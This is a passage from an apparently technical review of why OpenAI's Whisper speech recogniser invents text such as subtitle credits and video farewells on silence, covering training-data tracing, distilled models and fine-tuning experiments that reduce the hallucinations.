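Other researchers look for the cause inside the translation model. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, found that hallucination often occurs alongside a deficient encoder and vulnerable cross-attention. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) examines the hypothesis that a model hallucinates when it relies too heavily on its own earlier output. Both accounts are compatible with faulty training data as the cause, since such data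 could weaken the model's link to the input. Raunak and colleagues found that cross-attention was narrower and more fixed for memorised examples than for random ones, a pattern that earlier work had reported for hallucinated translations.

### What Whisper's decoder writes without audio

Reid's *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* provides the best direct evidence for a language prior in Whisper. When the smallest version's decoder is given only padding and a first word chosen by hand, its output follows common word pairs.

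OpenAI never trained this decoder on text alone, so it must have learnt the pairs from transcripts while learning to transcribe. It had also learnt something about what words mean. One unit in its first layer responded mainly to words about food, another to numbers such as "20th", and a third to verbs for moving things. Reid concluded that the decoder by itself acts as a weak language model.

This supports the claim that Whisper falls back on likely text when the encoder supplies no speech. But because Reid chose the first word, the experiment does not show which word Whisper would have started with, or whether it would have written anything. Reid was asked in the comments about music and nature sounds, and replied that the model produces either no transcript or unrelated text.

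The word pairs also come from the same transcripts as any memorised caption. If many training transcripts contain "thanks for watching", a decoder that has learnt only word pairs will favour "for" after "thanks" and may well continue with "watching". A language prior learnt from video captions will therefore produce text that resembles them even if the model has stored no whole caption and has learnt nothing about silence, so the resemblance alone can't show which explanation is correct.

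It would be more informative to compare silence, music and speech too garbled to understand. The language prior predicts similar phrases for all three, while the caption rule predicts credits mainly for silence and music. Existing results are mixed. In the AphasiaBank interviews, video phrases made up only a small part of the invented text, which suggests that Whisper treats speech differently from silence. But large-v2 wrote "thank you" and "bye bye" when transcribing stuttered speech, where a rule about silence or closing music should not apply.

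## Which invented phrases can be traced to the training data?

The more specific an invented phrase is, the more confidently it can be traced to the training data. If a recogniser outputs a particular translator's name when the audio is silent, its training transcripts almost certainly contained that name, whereas it could have learned "thank you" from almost any collection of speech.

Barański and colleagues scored Whisper's invented phrases with an n-gram model of ordinary English, which estimates how probable a phrase is from counts of short word sequences. "Thank you" scored as common English. A subtitle credit to the community of Amara.org, a website where volunteers caption videos, scored as very improbable, yet it recurred in Whisper's output. Each extra word tends to lower the score, so the credit's length may explain part of the gap. But length can't explain why Whisper repeatedly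 produced the credit rather than one of the many more probable sentences of the same length.

### Credits that contain a name

In the best-known example, quoted in Healy's *The Sound of Silence*, a user reported that Whisper always transcribed complete silence in Arabic as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". A commenter on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion copied by the site frontpage, pointed to a real person of that name who appears to be a translator. Nobody seems to have published the subtitle file that Whisper learnt the credit from.

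The word "translation" is puzzling because it suggests Arabic subtitles for speech in another language. Radford and colleagues left out pairs whose audio and transcript were detected as being in different languages, unless the transcript was in English, so Arabic subtitles for an English film should have been removed. Some may have got through because the recording had little speech from which to detect a language. The credit would probably then have stayed in the transcript, since Radford and colleagues trained on raw transcripts with hardly any standardisation.

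The German example is easier to trace. Users reported "Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017" ("Subtitling by ZDF for funk, 2017"). ZDF is a public broadcaster, and funk is an online network for young people that started in October 2016. One developer generated 23 seconds of digital silence, set the language to German and got a variant, "Untertitel im Auftrag des ZDF, 2017" ("Subtitles on behalf of ZDF, 2017"). The developer pointed to the end of a 2017 video from funk's mathematics series, *musstewissen Mathe*, as a likely place to find that line.

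The ZDF credit is the closest match between an invented phrase and a public caption. The broadcaster, the year and the position at the end of a video all fit. But ZDF probably put the same credit on many videos, so the match points to a series of captions rather than to one file.

The table lists further examples, translated into English, roughly from the most specific to the least.

| Language | Invented text | When users got it | Specific detail |
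|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" | Silence | A person's full name |
| German | "Subtitling by ZDF for funk, 2017" | Silence | Broadcaster, network and year |
| Russian | "Subtitles made by DimaTorzok" | Pauses, silence or music | A screen name |
| Czech | "Subtitles created by JohnyX" | Music | A screen name |
| English | "Subtitles made by the community of Amara.org" | Noise | A website |
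| Vietnamese | A request to subscribe to the "lalaschool" channel | French speech | A channel name |
| Turkish | "Subtitles M.K." | Silence or noise | Initials |
| Romanian | "Don't forget to like and subscribe" | End of a transcript | None |
| German | "Thank you very much" | Silence | None |

These are user reports, so they show that the phrases occur but not how often. The Vietnamese example comes from *Hallucinated text output when speaking in mixed languages*, a complaint about a dictation app. The complaint does not identify the app's recogniser, which may not be Whisper. The user had set the output to Vietnamese and then spoken French, so silence was not the trigger.

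The Russian credit has become familiar enough to have its own anonymous web page, *Who Is DimaTorzok?*. According to the page, people have seen the phrase in Telegram voice-message transcripts and in automatic captions from several video editors. The page says DimaTorzok is apparently the pseudonym of a volunteer who subtitled other people's videos, and it rejects a rumour that this person planted the name to trick AI models. It offers no subtitle file or other evidence for either claim, but ordinary subtitling credits are enough to explain the output.

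Named credits may be more prominent in languages other than English because those languages had less training data. Whisper's 2022 data averaged only about 1,200 hours for each of them. Suppose one such language has 1,000 windows in which a caption accompanies silence, and one translator signed 200 of them. If every other caption is rarer, a decoder that always picks the most likely text will write that translator's name. If English had 100,000 such windows, 200 credits would make up only 0.2% of the captions, and a common farewell would outnumber the credits.

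Users disagree about where OpenAI found the captions. Some commenters on Hacker News blamed subtitle files for pirated films. One said that Whisper's Chinese output included a notice to delete a file after 48 hours, which volunteer subtitlers add to such films. Another had never seen large-v3 produce this notice, but had seen it produce requests to like and share a video, and thought YouTube was the more likely source.

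The Chinese bug report *在长时间视频中,字幕出现无中生有的私货。* has evidence for a third kind of source, the captions of amateur subtitling groups. It is about text that appears from nowhere in the subtitles of long videos. The user was making Chinese subtitles for Japanese videos with Whisper's medium model, and the output included a nickname for a subtitler and a request for tips. Another user blamed the groups' captions, whose credits appear when nobody is speaking. OpenAI could have used all of these sources, and we can't tell from the phrases alone which it did use.

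### Video farewells in a news broadcast

Farewells and requests to subscribe are weaker evidence than names, because thousands of presenters say them aloud, but they still suggest that a model learnt from online video. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* makes this argument from a single Ethiopian news broadcast, which the project transcribed from the Internet Archive's television news collection. The 2011 broadcast was in Amharic and made no reference to social media.

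Both versions of Whisper that the project tried added English phrases typical of the end of a YouTube video. In the large-v1 transcript, requests to share the video and subscribe begin just before the tenth minute, and requests to subscribe still appear at the thirtieth. One version of the request fills 39 lines in a row. Large-v3 added lines about leaving questions in the comments, hoping viewers had enjoyed the video and seeing them in the next one.

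The 39 lines are weaker evidence than 39 independent inventions would be. Most begin exactly 30 seconds after the previous one, which is the length of Whisper's window. The software can pass each window's text to the next. If it did so here, the early requests made the later ones more likely, and the lines are closer to a single invention that was repeated.

Large-v3 also transcribes Amharic very badly, so the decoder could make little use of even clear speech. GDELT's test therefore doesn't isolate silence as the trigger. It suggests that Whisper can produce phrases typical of video endings whenever it gets little usable information from the audio, as we would expect if it were relying on its language prior.

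GDELT concludes that OpenAI made little effort to clean its data between the two versions. Large-v3 may instead have learned to produce the wording from large-v2's transcripts, which made up most of its training data. Either way, the wording is too general to show that Whisper had memorised a particular caption.

A phrase can also sound like a copied video caption without being one. In *Whisper API hallucinating on empty sections*, a user reports getting "Click now for my last video about ChatGPT-3" four times in a row. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and released large-v2 in December, so that model's training data is very unlikely to have included a video about ChatGPT. If large-v2 produced the line, it must have combined pieces it had learned separately, perhaps because the app had supplied the name "ChatGPT" as context. But the service might have been running a newer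 model by then, and the line could be a copy from that model's training data.

"Thank you" is the weakest evidence of memorised training data, since other companies' models invent it too. *MECAT* (2025), a benchmark for models that describe audio, includes several models' outputs for two silent clips. Audio Flamingo 3 reported a voice saying "Thank you" in both, and MiMo-Audio-Instruct reported one in the first. Qwen2.5-Omni reported "you" in the second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found no speech in either.

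If models trained on different data all write "thank you", the phrase isn't evidence of anything particular to Whisper's data. But the models may not be fully independent. Some audio models, such as Qwen2-Audio, reuse Whisper's encoder, and others may have been trained on Whisper's transcripts.

### A lexicon of 40,891 phrases

The lexicon of invented phrases that Zolkepli compiled combines four public lists.

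| List | How it was compiled | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues, full list | Whisper's output on non-speech audio | 30,407 |
| Barański and colleagues, short list | Selected from the full list | 294 |
| A community list | Users' contributions in many languages | 7,889 |
| NVIDIA's filter lists | Phrases in 23 languages that NVIDIA removes from machine-made transcripts | 3,028 |

The four lists have very little in common, partly because they cover different languages. They add up to 41,618 entries, only 727 more than the merged lexicon, and the short list accounts for up to 294 of those 727 duplicates. A fifth list would probably add many more phrases.

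Most entries are not stock phrases. About nine in ten of the entries Zolkepli considered for speech synthesis had appeared only once, and many of these are fragments of longer sentences. Others are loops recorded as phrases, such as one Gujarati character repeated seven times. Zolkepli synthesised only the 3,882 entries that had appeared at least twice. These cover 85 languages and have a median length of two words.

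Zolkepli describes Whisper's hallucinations as a small set of phrases that can be listed. This description fits the recurring entries much better than the rest. But the recurring entries are the least useful for tracing a source, because a two-word phrase rarely contains a name or date that would identify the source.

The lexicon records models' output, not their training data. More than half of large-v3's transcripts of the voice-free recordings match an entry exactly, which shows that Whisper produces the same phrases across recordings. Showing that it copies captions would require comparing the entries with human-written captions.

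### What a match can and cannot show

OpenAI has never released Whisper's training data, so a match between an invented phrase and a public caption is indirect evidence that the phrase came from that data. The match shows that OpenAI could have collected the caption, but not whether it did, how many copies the data contained, or what audio accompanied them.

The indirect evidence is still strong for a full name or a dated credit. Suppose a model that has not learnt a translator's name writes "translation by", then gives the right first name a probability of one in 1,000 and the right surname one in 100,000. The chance of it producing the full name is one in 100 million. Such a model would be practically unable to produce the same name for many silent recordings, so a name that recurs this way must have come from the training data, even though nobody can say which file contained it.

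The evidence that farewells come from the training data is weaker. Koenecke and colleagues connect the YouTube-style language in Whisper's output with press reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos for training its language model GPT-4. But those reports describe what OpenAI did with Whisper after building it. They make it more plausible that OpenAI also trained Whisper on YouTube, but they don't show that it did.

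Many invented phrases have no known source. Koenecke and colleagues list "Thanks for watching and Electric Unicorn", which Whisper added to a retelling of Cinderella. "Electric Unicorn" could be the screen name of a supporter whom a presenter thanked, or a chance combination of words.

Whisper may have learnt the general form of some invented sentences from its training data, then filled in names that were not in that data. After one segment, it produced a sentence directing readers to www.FEMA.gov, the site of the US disaster agency, for more information. After another, it produced one directing them to SnowBibbleDog.com to learn more. The two sentences have nearly the same structure, but only the first address belongs to a well-known organisation.

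Outputs that describe a sound, such as "meow", need a different explanation. A Hacker News commenter found that Whisper transcribed a speaker's sniffling in a Chinese video as "crying" and a cough as "door closing", with asterisks around the words. The "crying" label disappeared after the commenter cut out the sniffling.

Captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers often describe sounds in this way, and Whisper may well have learnt to do so from them. But matching a kind of sound to a suitable word is a general skill, even when the model picks the wrong word, so "Meow" can come from training on captions without being a memorised caption.

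Whisper may have copied "Electric Unicorn" or some of the other unmatched phrases from captions that nobody outside OpenAI has seen. Outsiders can't test this, because people delete videos and replace captions, and OpenAI has not published a list of what it collected. A phrase's absence from the public web therefore doesn't show that the training data lacked it. But if every unmatched phrase counts as a copy of something unseen, no search result could count against memorisation.

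Whisper's published weights allow only a weaker test. Researchers could compare the probability Whisper assigns to "Electric Unicorn" with the probabilities it assigns to thousands of similar names, much as the exposure measure ranks a planted sequence against random alternatives. But the method works only if the alternatives are equally likely before training, as random digits are. Names don't meet this condition, because "Electric Unicorn" may simply sound more natural than most of the alternatives.

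Frieske and Shi had access to their recogniser's training transcripts, and the phrases it invented seldom resembled them unless the researchers had deliberately repeated a faulty transcript. The recogniser was small and trained mostly on audiobooks, so the result may not hold for Whisper. Still, it is reasonable to expect from this that many of Whisper's one-off sentences are new text.

### Searching an open training set

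Researchers could properly test whether invented phrases come from training data by using a recogniser whose training data is open. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) provides the most suitable material. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues collected 3 million hours of English audio with 17 million transcripts from the public internet, and released the identifiers of the recordings. They also trained recognisers with Whisper's architecture on a filtered set of 1 million hours. Their medium model has a word error rate of 12.8% on short recordings, compared with 12.4% for the equivalent Whisper model.

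Ngo and colleagues' unfiltered data had many of the faults that people suspect in Whisper's. Some transcripts were unrelated to the audio, and others were incomplete or out of sync with it. To find these faults, the researchers compared each uploaded transcript with a machine-generated one for the same recording. Removing the recordings whose two transcripts differed too much cut the data from about 2.0 million hours to 0.9 million and lowered the smallest model's word error rate from 37.2% to 20.7%.

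Ngo and colleagues also removed transcripts in which a line was identical to the one before it, which cut 39.9% of the hours. Back-to-back repetition is therefore much more common in web transcripts than in the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues studied. If similar transcripts got through OpenAI's filters, Whisper may have learnt to loop partly from direct examples. Ngo and colleagues associate the repeated lines with machine-generated transcripts, which OpenAI tried to remove, so it is unclear how many remained.

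Two other open projects, OWSM and YODAS, could serve as comparisons. OWSM (Open Whisper-style Speech Model) is a reproduction of Whisper trained on a mix of academic speech collections. YODAS is a collection of YouTube audio and captions in many languages. No published study appears to have counted the stock phrases that accompany silence in any of these training sets and compared the counts with a model's output.

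Such a study would first cut the recordings into 30-second windows. A voice activity detector would pick out the windows that have a caption but no speech, and people would check a sample by ear. The researchers would then count how often each phrase appears in those windows and in the data as a whole. They would also run a recogniser trained on the same data on new clips of silence, noise and music, and count the phrases it invents.

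The table uses invented numbers for a training set with 100,000 captioned windows without speech and 10 million windows with speech.

| Phrase | Captions without speech | Captions with speech | Share of captions without speech | Share of all captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for watching" | 4,000 | 20,000 | 4% | 0.24% |
| The Amara.org credit | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 0.04% |
| "Thank you" | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1% | 1.99% |

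If the model has learnt that captions over silence are usually credits and farewells, its invented phrases should follow the ranking in the fourth column, with "thanks for watching" first. If it falls back on its language prior, they should follow the ranking in the last column, with "thank you" first. In English, Whisper writes "thank you" more than twice as often as "thanks for watching". This would support the language-prior explanation if Whisper's training data resembled this example, but the real counts are unknown.

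A closing credit over music usually differs completely from the machine-generated transcript of the same audio, so the filters that Ngo and colleagues used would probably have removed many of the audio-transcript pairs that the study needs. The researchers should therefore search the unfiltered collection and compare it with the output of the small model that Ngo and colleagues trained on data filtered only by language.

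For longer inventions, the researchers would also need to know how often a match occurs by chance. They could search the training transcripts for each invented sentence and for an equal number of ordinary sentences of the same length, taken from speech the model never trained on. If 5% of the inventions matched and 4% of the ordinary sentences did, the matches would be poor evidence of copying.

The OLMoASR data covers only English, so it can't be used to trace the Arabic or German credits. YODAS might help, but anyone who searched it would have to check when each caption was uploaded. People have been publishing subtitles made with Whisper since September 2022, and some of those files contain credits that Whisper invented. A later caption that reads "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" could be a copy of Whisper's mistake rather than the source of it.

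## Does changing the training data change what the model invents?

Retraining a model on changed data and checking whether its invented text changes is a stronger test than matching invented phrases to public captions.

Frieske and Shi tested this by adding mismatched transcripts to a small recogniser's training data. When mismatched pairs made up about 8% of the data, most of their models hallucinated on only 1–2% of the test recordings, but the model trained on a few transcripts repeated over many recordings did so on 8%. Clear patterns appeared only after they doubled the share of mismatched pairs to 16%.

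The natural test for Whisper would be to remove the captions that accompany silence and music from its training data, then retrain it from scratch. Only OpenAI has the data, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The existing evidence is less direct and comes from developers who have either trained new recognisers on transcripts generated by Whisper or trained Whisper itself a little further.

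### Recognisers trained on Whisper's transcripts

Human transcripts are expensive, so developers often use one recogniser to write the transcripts for training another. This is a form of distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate an existing one (the teacher). Any text the teacher invents can end up in the student's training data, so developers filter the transcripts before training.

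Distil-Whisper (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2023) is a fast English recogniser made in this way. The researchers used large-v2 to transcribe about 21,000 hours of audio from nine public speech collections. The collections already had transcripts, so the researchers compared the two versions and discarded any clip where the word error rate between them exceeded 10%.

If a speaker says "next slide please" and Whisper writes "thank you for watching", the word error rate is 133% and the filter discards the clip. It also discards a nine-word sentence with one misheard word, an error rate of 11%. At this limit, the filter removed 45.4% of the researchers' data, but in short training runs the student's average word error rate fell from 13.4% to 11.4%.

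kotoba-tech's *kotoba whisper v2.0* describes a Japanese model trained on television recordings filtered at the same 10% limit. About 7.2 million clips remained, averaging five seconds each.

NVIDIA's Granary corpus covers 25 European languages and takes much of its audio from YouTube, where captions are too unreliable to check transcripts against. Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025), in *Granary*, therefore looked for signs of error in Whisper's transcripts themselves. They used a voice activity detector to restrict Whisper large-v3 to stretches of speech, and dropped clips for which Whisper detected the wrong language. They then rejected transcripts that had repeated word sequences, abnormally long words, a phrase from a list of common inventions, or far too many or too few characters for the length of the audio. About 61% of the original 1.06 million hours remained.

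The list of common inventions includes a French subtitle credit to the broadcaster Radio-Canada, but also "Thank you very much". People often say that, particularly in the parliamentary speeches in the corpus, so the filter may also remove some correct transcripts.

Zolkepli argues that the student still learns to hallucinate despite such filters, because they discard the clips on which Whisper failed and the student never learns that those outputs were wrong. Speech collections already contain few clips without speech, so after filtering the student sees almost no audio whose correct transcript is empty. When it is later given silence, it responds as it learnt to from Whisper.

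This is plausible for Distil-Whisper, which is built partly from its teacher model, Whisper. Gandhi and colleagues copied the teacher's whole encoder, kept it fixed, and built the student's decoder from the teacher's first and last decoder layers. They trained the student to match both the teacher's output token and the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. The student could therefore pick up the teacher's tendencies even from clips that the teacher transcribed correctly.

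The argument is weaker for Canary-1B-v2, a speech recognition and translation model that NVIDIA trained largely on Granary. It has a different encoder and started from one of NVIDIA's own models, so Whisper could influence it only through the filtered transcripts. Zolkepli did not test any of these student models on the benchmark, so the claim that they inherited Whisper's behaviour on silence is an inference.

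The developers' own tests mostly used speech. Gandhi and colleagues compared Distil-Whisper with its teacher model on four sets of long recordings, including earnings calls and podcasts. They used the number of repeated five-word sequences as a sign of loops and the number of inserted words as a sign of invented text.

| Model | Repeated five-word sequences | Inserted words | Substituted words | Word error rate |
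|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 (teacher) | 23,792 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| Distil-Whisper (student) | 18,503 | 2.1% | 5.3% | 11.6% |
| wav2vec2 (CTC) | 7,971 | 4.8% | 18.9% | 28.3% |

The student model inserted about a third fewer words than its teacher and repeated itself less, although it misrecognised more words. A student can therefore hallucinate less than its teacher, at least on recordings that are mostly speech.

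It is unclear how much of this is due to the filter, because the student also has a decoder with two layers instead of 32, and its training audio came from curated speech collections. The researchers trained models with several filter limits but reported only their word error rates. The shallow decoder is unlikely to be the whole reason, because turbo, with four layers, loops more than large-v3.

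For Granary, Koluguri and colleagues trained a small English recogniser on 14,000 hours of their filtered data, and its average word error rate was 12.57%. The same recogniser trained on 23,500 hours from an earlier corpus reached 12.68%. The filtering evidently reduced the amount of data needed, but these tests measured only accuracy and cannot show what either model would write when given music.

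### Teaching the model to write nothing

The audio that a filter rejects can also serve as training data. Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025), in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, took 36,000 hours of non-speech audio from Granary's filtering steps, paired it with empty transcripts and added it to Canary's training data. They did this to counter hallucinations that Canary might inherit from Whisper's transcripts. So at least one of the pipelines that Zolkepli criticises restores some of the audio that was filtered out, as Zolkepli acknowledges elsewhere in the same paper as the criticism.

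The non-speech audio made up about 2% of Canary's 1.7 million training hours. Parakeet, the smaller model released with it, may not have been trained on any. Parakeet used the transcription part of Canary's training data, which NVIDIA lists separately from the non-speech audio.

Canary still writes text when nobody is speaking. Its model card, NVIDIA's *Canary 1B v2*, reports an average of 134.7 characters per minute on 48 hours of audio from MUSAN, a collection that includes music and noise. That is about the length of "thank you for watching" written six times. The average could come from a few words in most clips or long loops in a few clips, and singing could account for some of the text. The card gives no figure for a version of Canary trained without the 36,000 hours of non-speech audio, so the benefit of including them is unknown.

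A smaller experiment has the same gap. In *Listen Like a Teacher*, Tripathi, Menon and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) Whisper-small on noisy speech, and 1% of the training clips were pure noise with empty transcripts. On Arabic speech at various noise levels, fine-tuning lowered the average word error rate from 231% to 63%. But all the fine-tuned models in the comparison were trained on the noise clips, so the improvement could equally have come from the extra Arabic speech.

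Two versions of Whisper that the Malaysian company Mesolitica fine-tuned for Malay show more clearly what such training can do. Mesolitica's published training data includes many AudioSet clips, some of which contain only noise. Zolkepli tested both fine-tuned models alongside the OpenAI models they were based on.

| Test | large-v2 | Malaysian version of large-v2 | turbo | Malaysian version of turbo |
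|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote words for silence | 85.7% | 35.7% | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words for music | 98.7% | 69.7% | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Wrote words for other non-speech sounds | 98.8% | 76.0% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Recovered stock phrases that a voice really spoke | 63.6% | 31.3% | 68.0% | 41.1% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10.6% |
| Character error rate, median of 58 languages | 9.7% | 105.1% | 7.8% | 125.9% |

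The Malaysian version of turbo was by far the least likely of the five models in the benchmark to write anything. It wrote words for 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, against large-v3's 69.8%, and wrote nothing for 58% of the clips in which a voice repeated a word or phrase.

Zolkepli concludes that this model learnt to write less in general, even when there is real speech, rather than to detect the absence of speech. The deleted repetitions support this reading, but the low recovery rate could have another cause. The spoken phrases cover 83 languages, and training on Malay badly damaged both models' accuracy in most other languages. The Malaysian version of large-v2 still wrote words for 76% of the non-speech sounds but recovered even fewer phrases than the quieter model, so a model can lose the phrases without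 learning to write less in general.

Neither fine-tune stopped the looping. On the clips with a known number of repeats, the 95th percentile of the ratio of copies written to copies spoken was 18.3 for turbo, and 55.0 and 73.3 for the Malaysian models. Loops also inflated the quiet model's word error rate on real Malaysian speech, which fell from 60.7% to 33.9% when Zolkepli left out the roughly 1% of clips that contained a loop.

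### Stock phrases as real speech

If silent examples alone teach a model to write less, it may also need recordings in which somebody really says the suppressed phrases, such as "thank you for watching". The model would then have to use the audio to decide whether to write them. Zolkepli tested this idea by fine-tuning large-v3 on two sets of data.

The first set has 36,183 clips, 77% of which have an empty transcript. These are non-speech sounds, music, silence and noisy recordings on which Whisper had failed. The rest are Malay speech and speech with a known number of repeats. The second set adds 22,845 synthetic recordings of stock phrases from the lexicon to the same clips, each with the phrase as its transcript. This lowers the share of empty transcripts to 47%.

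Most of the runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, the correction is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + 2BA$$

*B* is an *m* × *r* matrix and *A* is *r* × *n*. The rank *r* controls how much the model can change. One of Whisper's 1,280 × 1,280 attention matrices has about 1.6 million weights, while a rank-8 correction has 20,480.

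Zolkepli tried 33 configurations. Thirty of them combined five ranks, three learning rates (how far the weights move at each step) and two choices of which matrices to correct. The other three changed all the weights. Each configuration ran once on each data set, for 1,000 steps of 16 clips, so the two runs of each configuration differed only in whether the data included the spoken stock phrases.

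Adding the spoken phrases to the training data made the model produce text less often on the 4,421 real recordings in which a detector found no speech. This happened in 31 of the 33 pairs, and the median reduction was 11.8 percentage points. In 32 pairs, the model also recovered more of the spoken phrases in the test set, with a median gain of 18.6 points. Accuracy on English audiobooks hardly changed.

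The first result is surprising because the model wrote less after training on fewer clips with empty transcripts. Each run trained on about 16,000 clips, of which about 12,300 had an empty transcript in the first data set but only 7,500 in the second. Without the spoken phrases, 28 of the 33 runs still wrote words for more than 90% of the real recordings.

The next table shows three of the pairs. All three used the highest learning rate and corrected both the attention and feed-forward matrices.

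| Model | Spoken stock phrases in training | Wrote words for recordings without speech | Recovered spoken phrases | Word error rate, English | Character error rate, mean of 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v3, unmodified | – | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Rank 16 | No | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| Rank 16 | Yes | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| Rank 64 | No | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
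| Rank 64 | Yes | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Rank 128 | No | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
| Rank 128 | Yes | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |

Zolkepli picks the rank-64 run with spoken phrases as the best. That model wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips, compared with 26 for the unmodified model. It also more than halved the rate of invented text on real recordings and recovered more spoken phrases than the unmodified model did.

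But this run belongs to one of the two pairs in which the spoken phrases made the model write words for more of the recordings. Its partner wrote words for just 15.0% of them, but missed nearly half the spoken phrases. The run's own English word error rate is also just above the 4.0% limit that Zolkepli uses elsewhere to decide which models are worth deploying. Among the runs within that limit, the rank-16 run wrote words for the smallest share of the recordings, which was still 61.1%.

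The pairs are good evidence that the added clips helped, because little else differed within each pair. But they are closer to one experiment repeated at 33 settings than to 33 independent experiments, because all the runs used the same data, test clips and random seed.

It is also unclear which feature of the added clips helped. They introduced stock phrases, but also short utterances and dozens of languages, and they lowered the share of empty transcripts. Zolkepli regards that lower share as part of how the method works. A further set of runs could have tested the role of wording by adding the same number of synthetic clips of ordinary phrases. If those models had invented equally little text, any varied speech would do, whatever its wording. The gain in recovered phrases needs extra caution, because the same speech synthesisers produced the training and test clips, and the model may have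 become better at recognising those voices.

Every fine-tuned model did worse than the original on the test of 58 languages. The best had a mean character error rate of 38.1%, compared with 30.5% for the original. The spoken phrases limited the damage. The median error rate was 46.0% with them and 60.7% without them. Zolkepli does not know whether longer training would restore the lost accuracy or whether this data lowers it permanently. Most of the models did about as well as the original on English, so a developer who tested only English would have missed the problem.

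Choosing between the two data sets by training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, would also have led a developer to pick the worse one, which had no spoken phrases. Of the 30 LoRA runs on that data set, 28 ended with a lower loss than every LoRA run with spoken phrases, because an empty transcript is easy to predict.

### Which weights have to change?

Half of the LoRA configurations adapted only Whisper's attention matrices, and the other half also adapted the feed-forward matrices. When the training data included the spoken phrases, adapting both made the model quieter than adapting attention alone in all 15 comparisons at the same rank and learning rate. The median difference was 13.3 percentage points.

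The number of trainable weights does not explain this. A rank-8 correction to both the attention and feed-forward matrices has 14.4 million weights, and the best such model wrote words for 69.5% of the real recordings. A rank-64 correction to attention alone has 62.9 million weights, and that model, trained at the same learning rate, wrote words for 89.6%. Without the spoken phrases, correcting the feed-forward matrices as well made no consistent difference.

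Zolkepli concludes that learning to stop happens in the feed-forward layers. The experiment doesn't show whether those layers are in Whisper's encoder or its decoder, because the published numbers of trainable weights imply that the corrections covered both.

*Calm-Whisper*, by Wang and colleagues, seems at first to contradict this, since it reduced hallucination by changing attention alone. Each decoder layer in large-v3 has 20 self-attention heads. The researchers switched off one head number at a time across the decoder layers and ran the model on city noises from UrbanSound8K. Switching off head 1 lowered the hallucination rate by more than 30 percentage points. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered it from 99.97% to 24.10%, so the researchers attribute over 75% of the hallucinations to these three heads.

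The three head numbers refer to 96 separate heads, because each number marks a position in each of 32 layers. Nothing in training makes heads with the same number do the same job in different layers, so a search through individual heads might find a smaller group.

The heads' contributions to hallucination also don't simply add up. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together left a higher hallucination rate than switching off head 1 alone. Switching off head 0 as well as the group of three raised the hallucination rate from 24.10% to 28.91% and the word error rate on clean audiobooks from 3.57% to 15.87%.

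Wang and colleagues then restored all the heads and fine-tuned only heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer. They trained them on 105 hours of noise, music and other non-speech audio with empty transcripts. For comparison, they fine-tuned the entire decoder on the same data.

| Model | Hallucination rate on city noise | Word error rate, clean audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| large-v3, unmodified | 99.97% | 2.12% |
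| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Three heads fine-tuned, 3 passes over the data | 69.79% | 2.16% |
| Three heads fine-tuned, 5 passes | 15.51% | 2.19% |
| Entire decoder fine-tuned, 3 passes | 0.01% | 100% |

The best version cut hallucination by 84% with almost no loss of accuracy on audiobooks. It reduced long inventions as well as stray words such as "so", with the number of inventions longer than five tokens falling from 742 to 91. When the entire decoder was trained on the same data, the model had a word error rate of 100% and output almost nothing on noise, which suggests that it had stopped producing text.

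The two studies suggest two ways to stop a model from returning blank transcripts. Wang and colleagues limited which weights could change, while Zolkepli added speech to the training data. The results on attention are also compatible, because the studies used different training data and Zolkepli tested on recordings that had already made large-v3 fail.

*Calm-Whisper* may also have drawbacks that its tests could not reveal. The researchers measured accuracy only on English audiobooks, and most of Zolkepli's damaged models also did well on these. Nobody has reported whether Calm-Whisper can still transcribe a short spoken "thank you", or how it performs in other languages.

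### Deleting the captions or replacing them

These experiments show that a small amount of training data can teach Whisper to stop inventing text, but they do not show why it invented text in the first place. Training on empty transcripts could work whether Whisper had learnt to output credits when it heard music or was falling back on common phrases.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train three recognisers from scratch, each on a different version of the same web data, which could come from the open OLMoASR collection. The first version would keep the captions over non-speech audio. The second would remove both those captions and their audio. The third would keep the audio but replace the captions with empty transcripts.

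| Captions over non-speech audio | Prediction if the model learnt from these captions | Prediction if it falls back on its language prior |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Credits and farewells | Phrases common in all transcripts |
| Deleted with their audio | Credits and farewells become rare | Little change |
| Replaced with empty transcripts | Little or no text | Little or no text |

Only deleting training data clearly distinguishes between the two explanations. The fine-tuning studies all resemble the last row of the table, where both explanations predict the same result. Amid and colleagues' experiment, which taught a recogniser to write nothing for silent gaps, also resembles that row.

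Distil-Whisper comes closer to testing deletion alone, because its filter removed mismatched transcripts without adding empty ones. But its encoder and initial decoder weights came from a Whisper model already trained on the original captions. A clean test needs a recogniser trained without those captions and without weights or transcripts from a model trained on them.

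## Which warning signs can a deployed system compute from the audio and the transcript?

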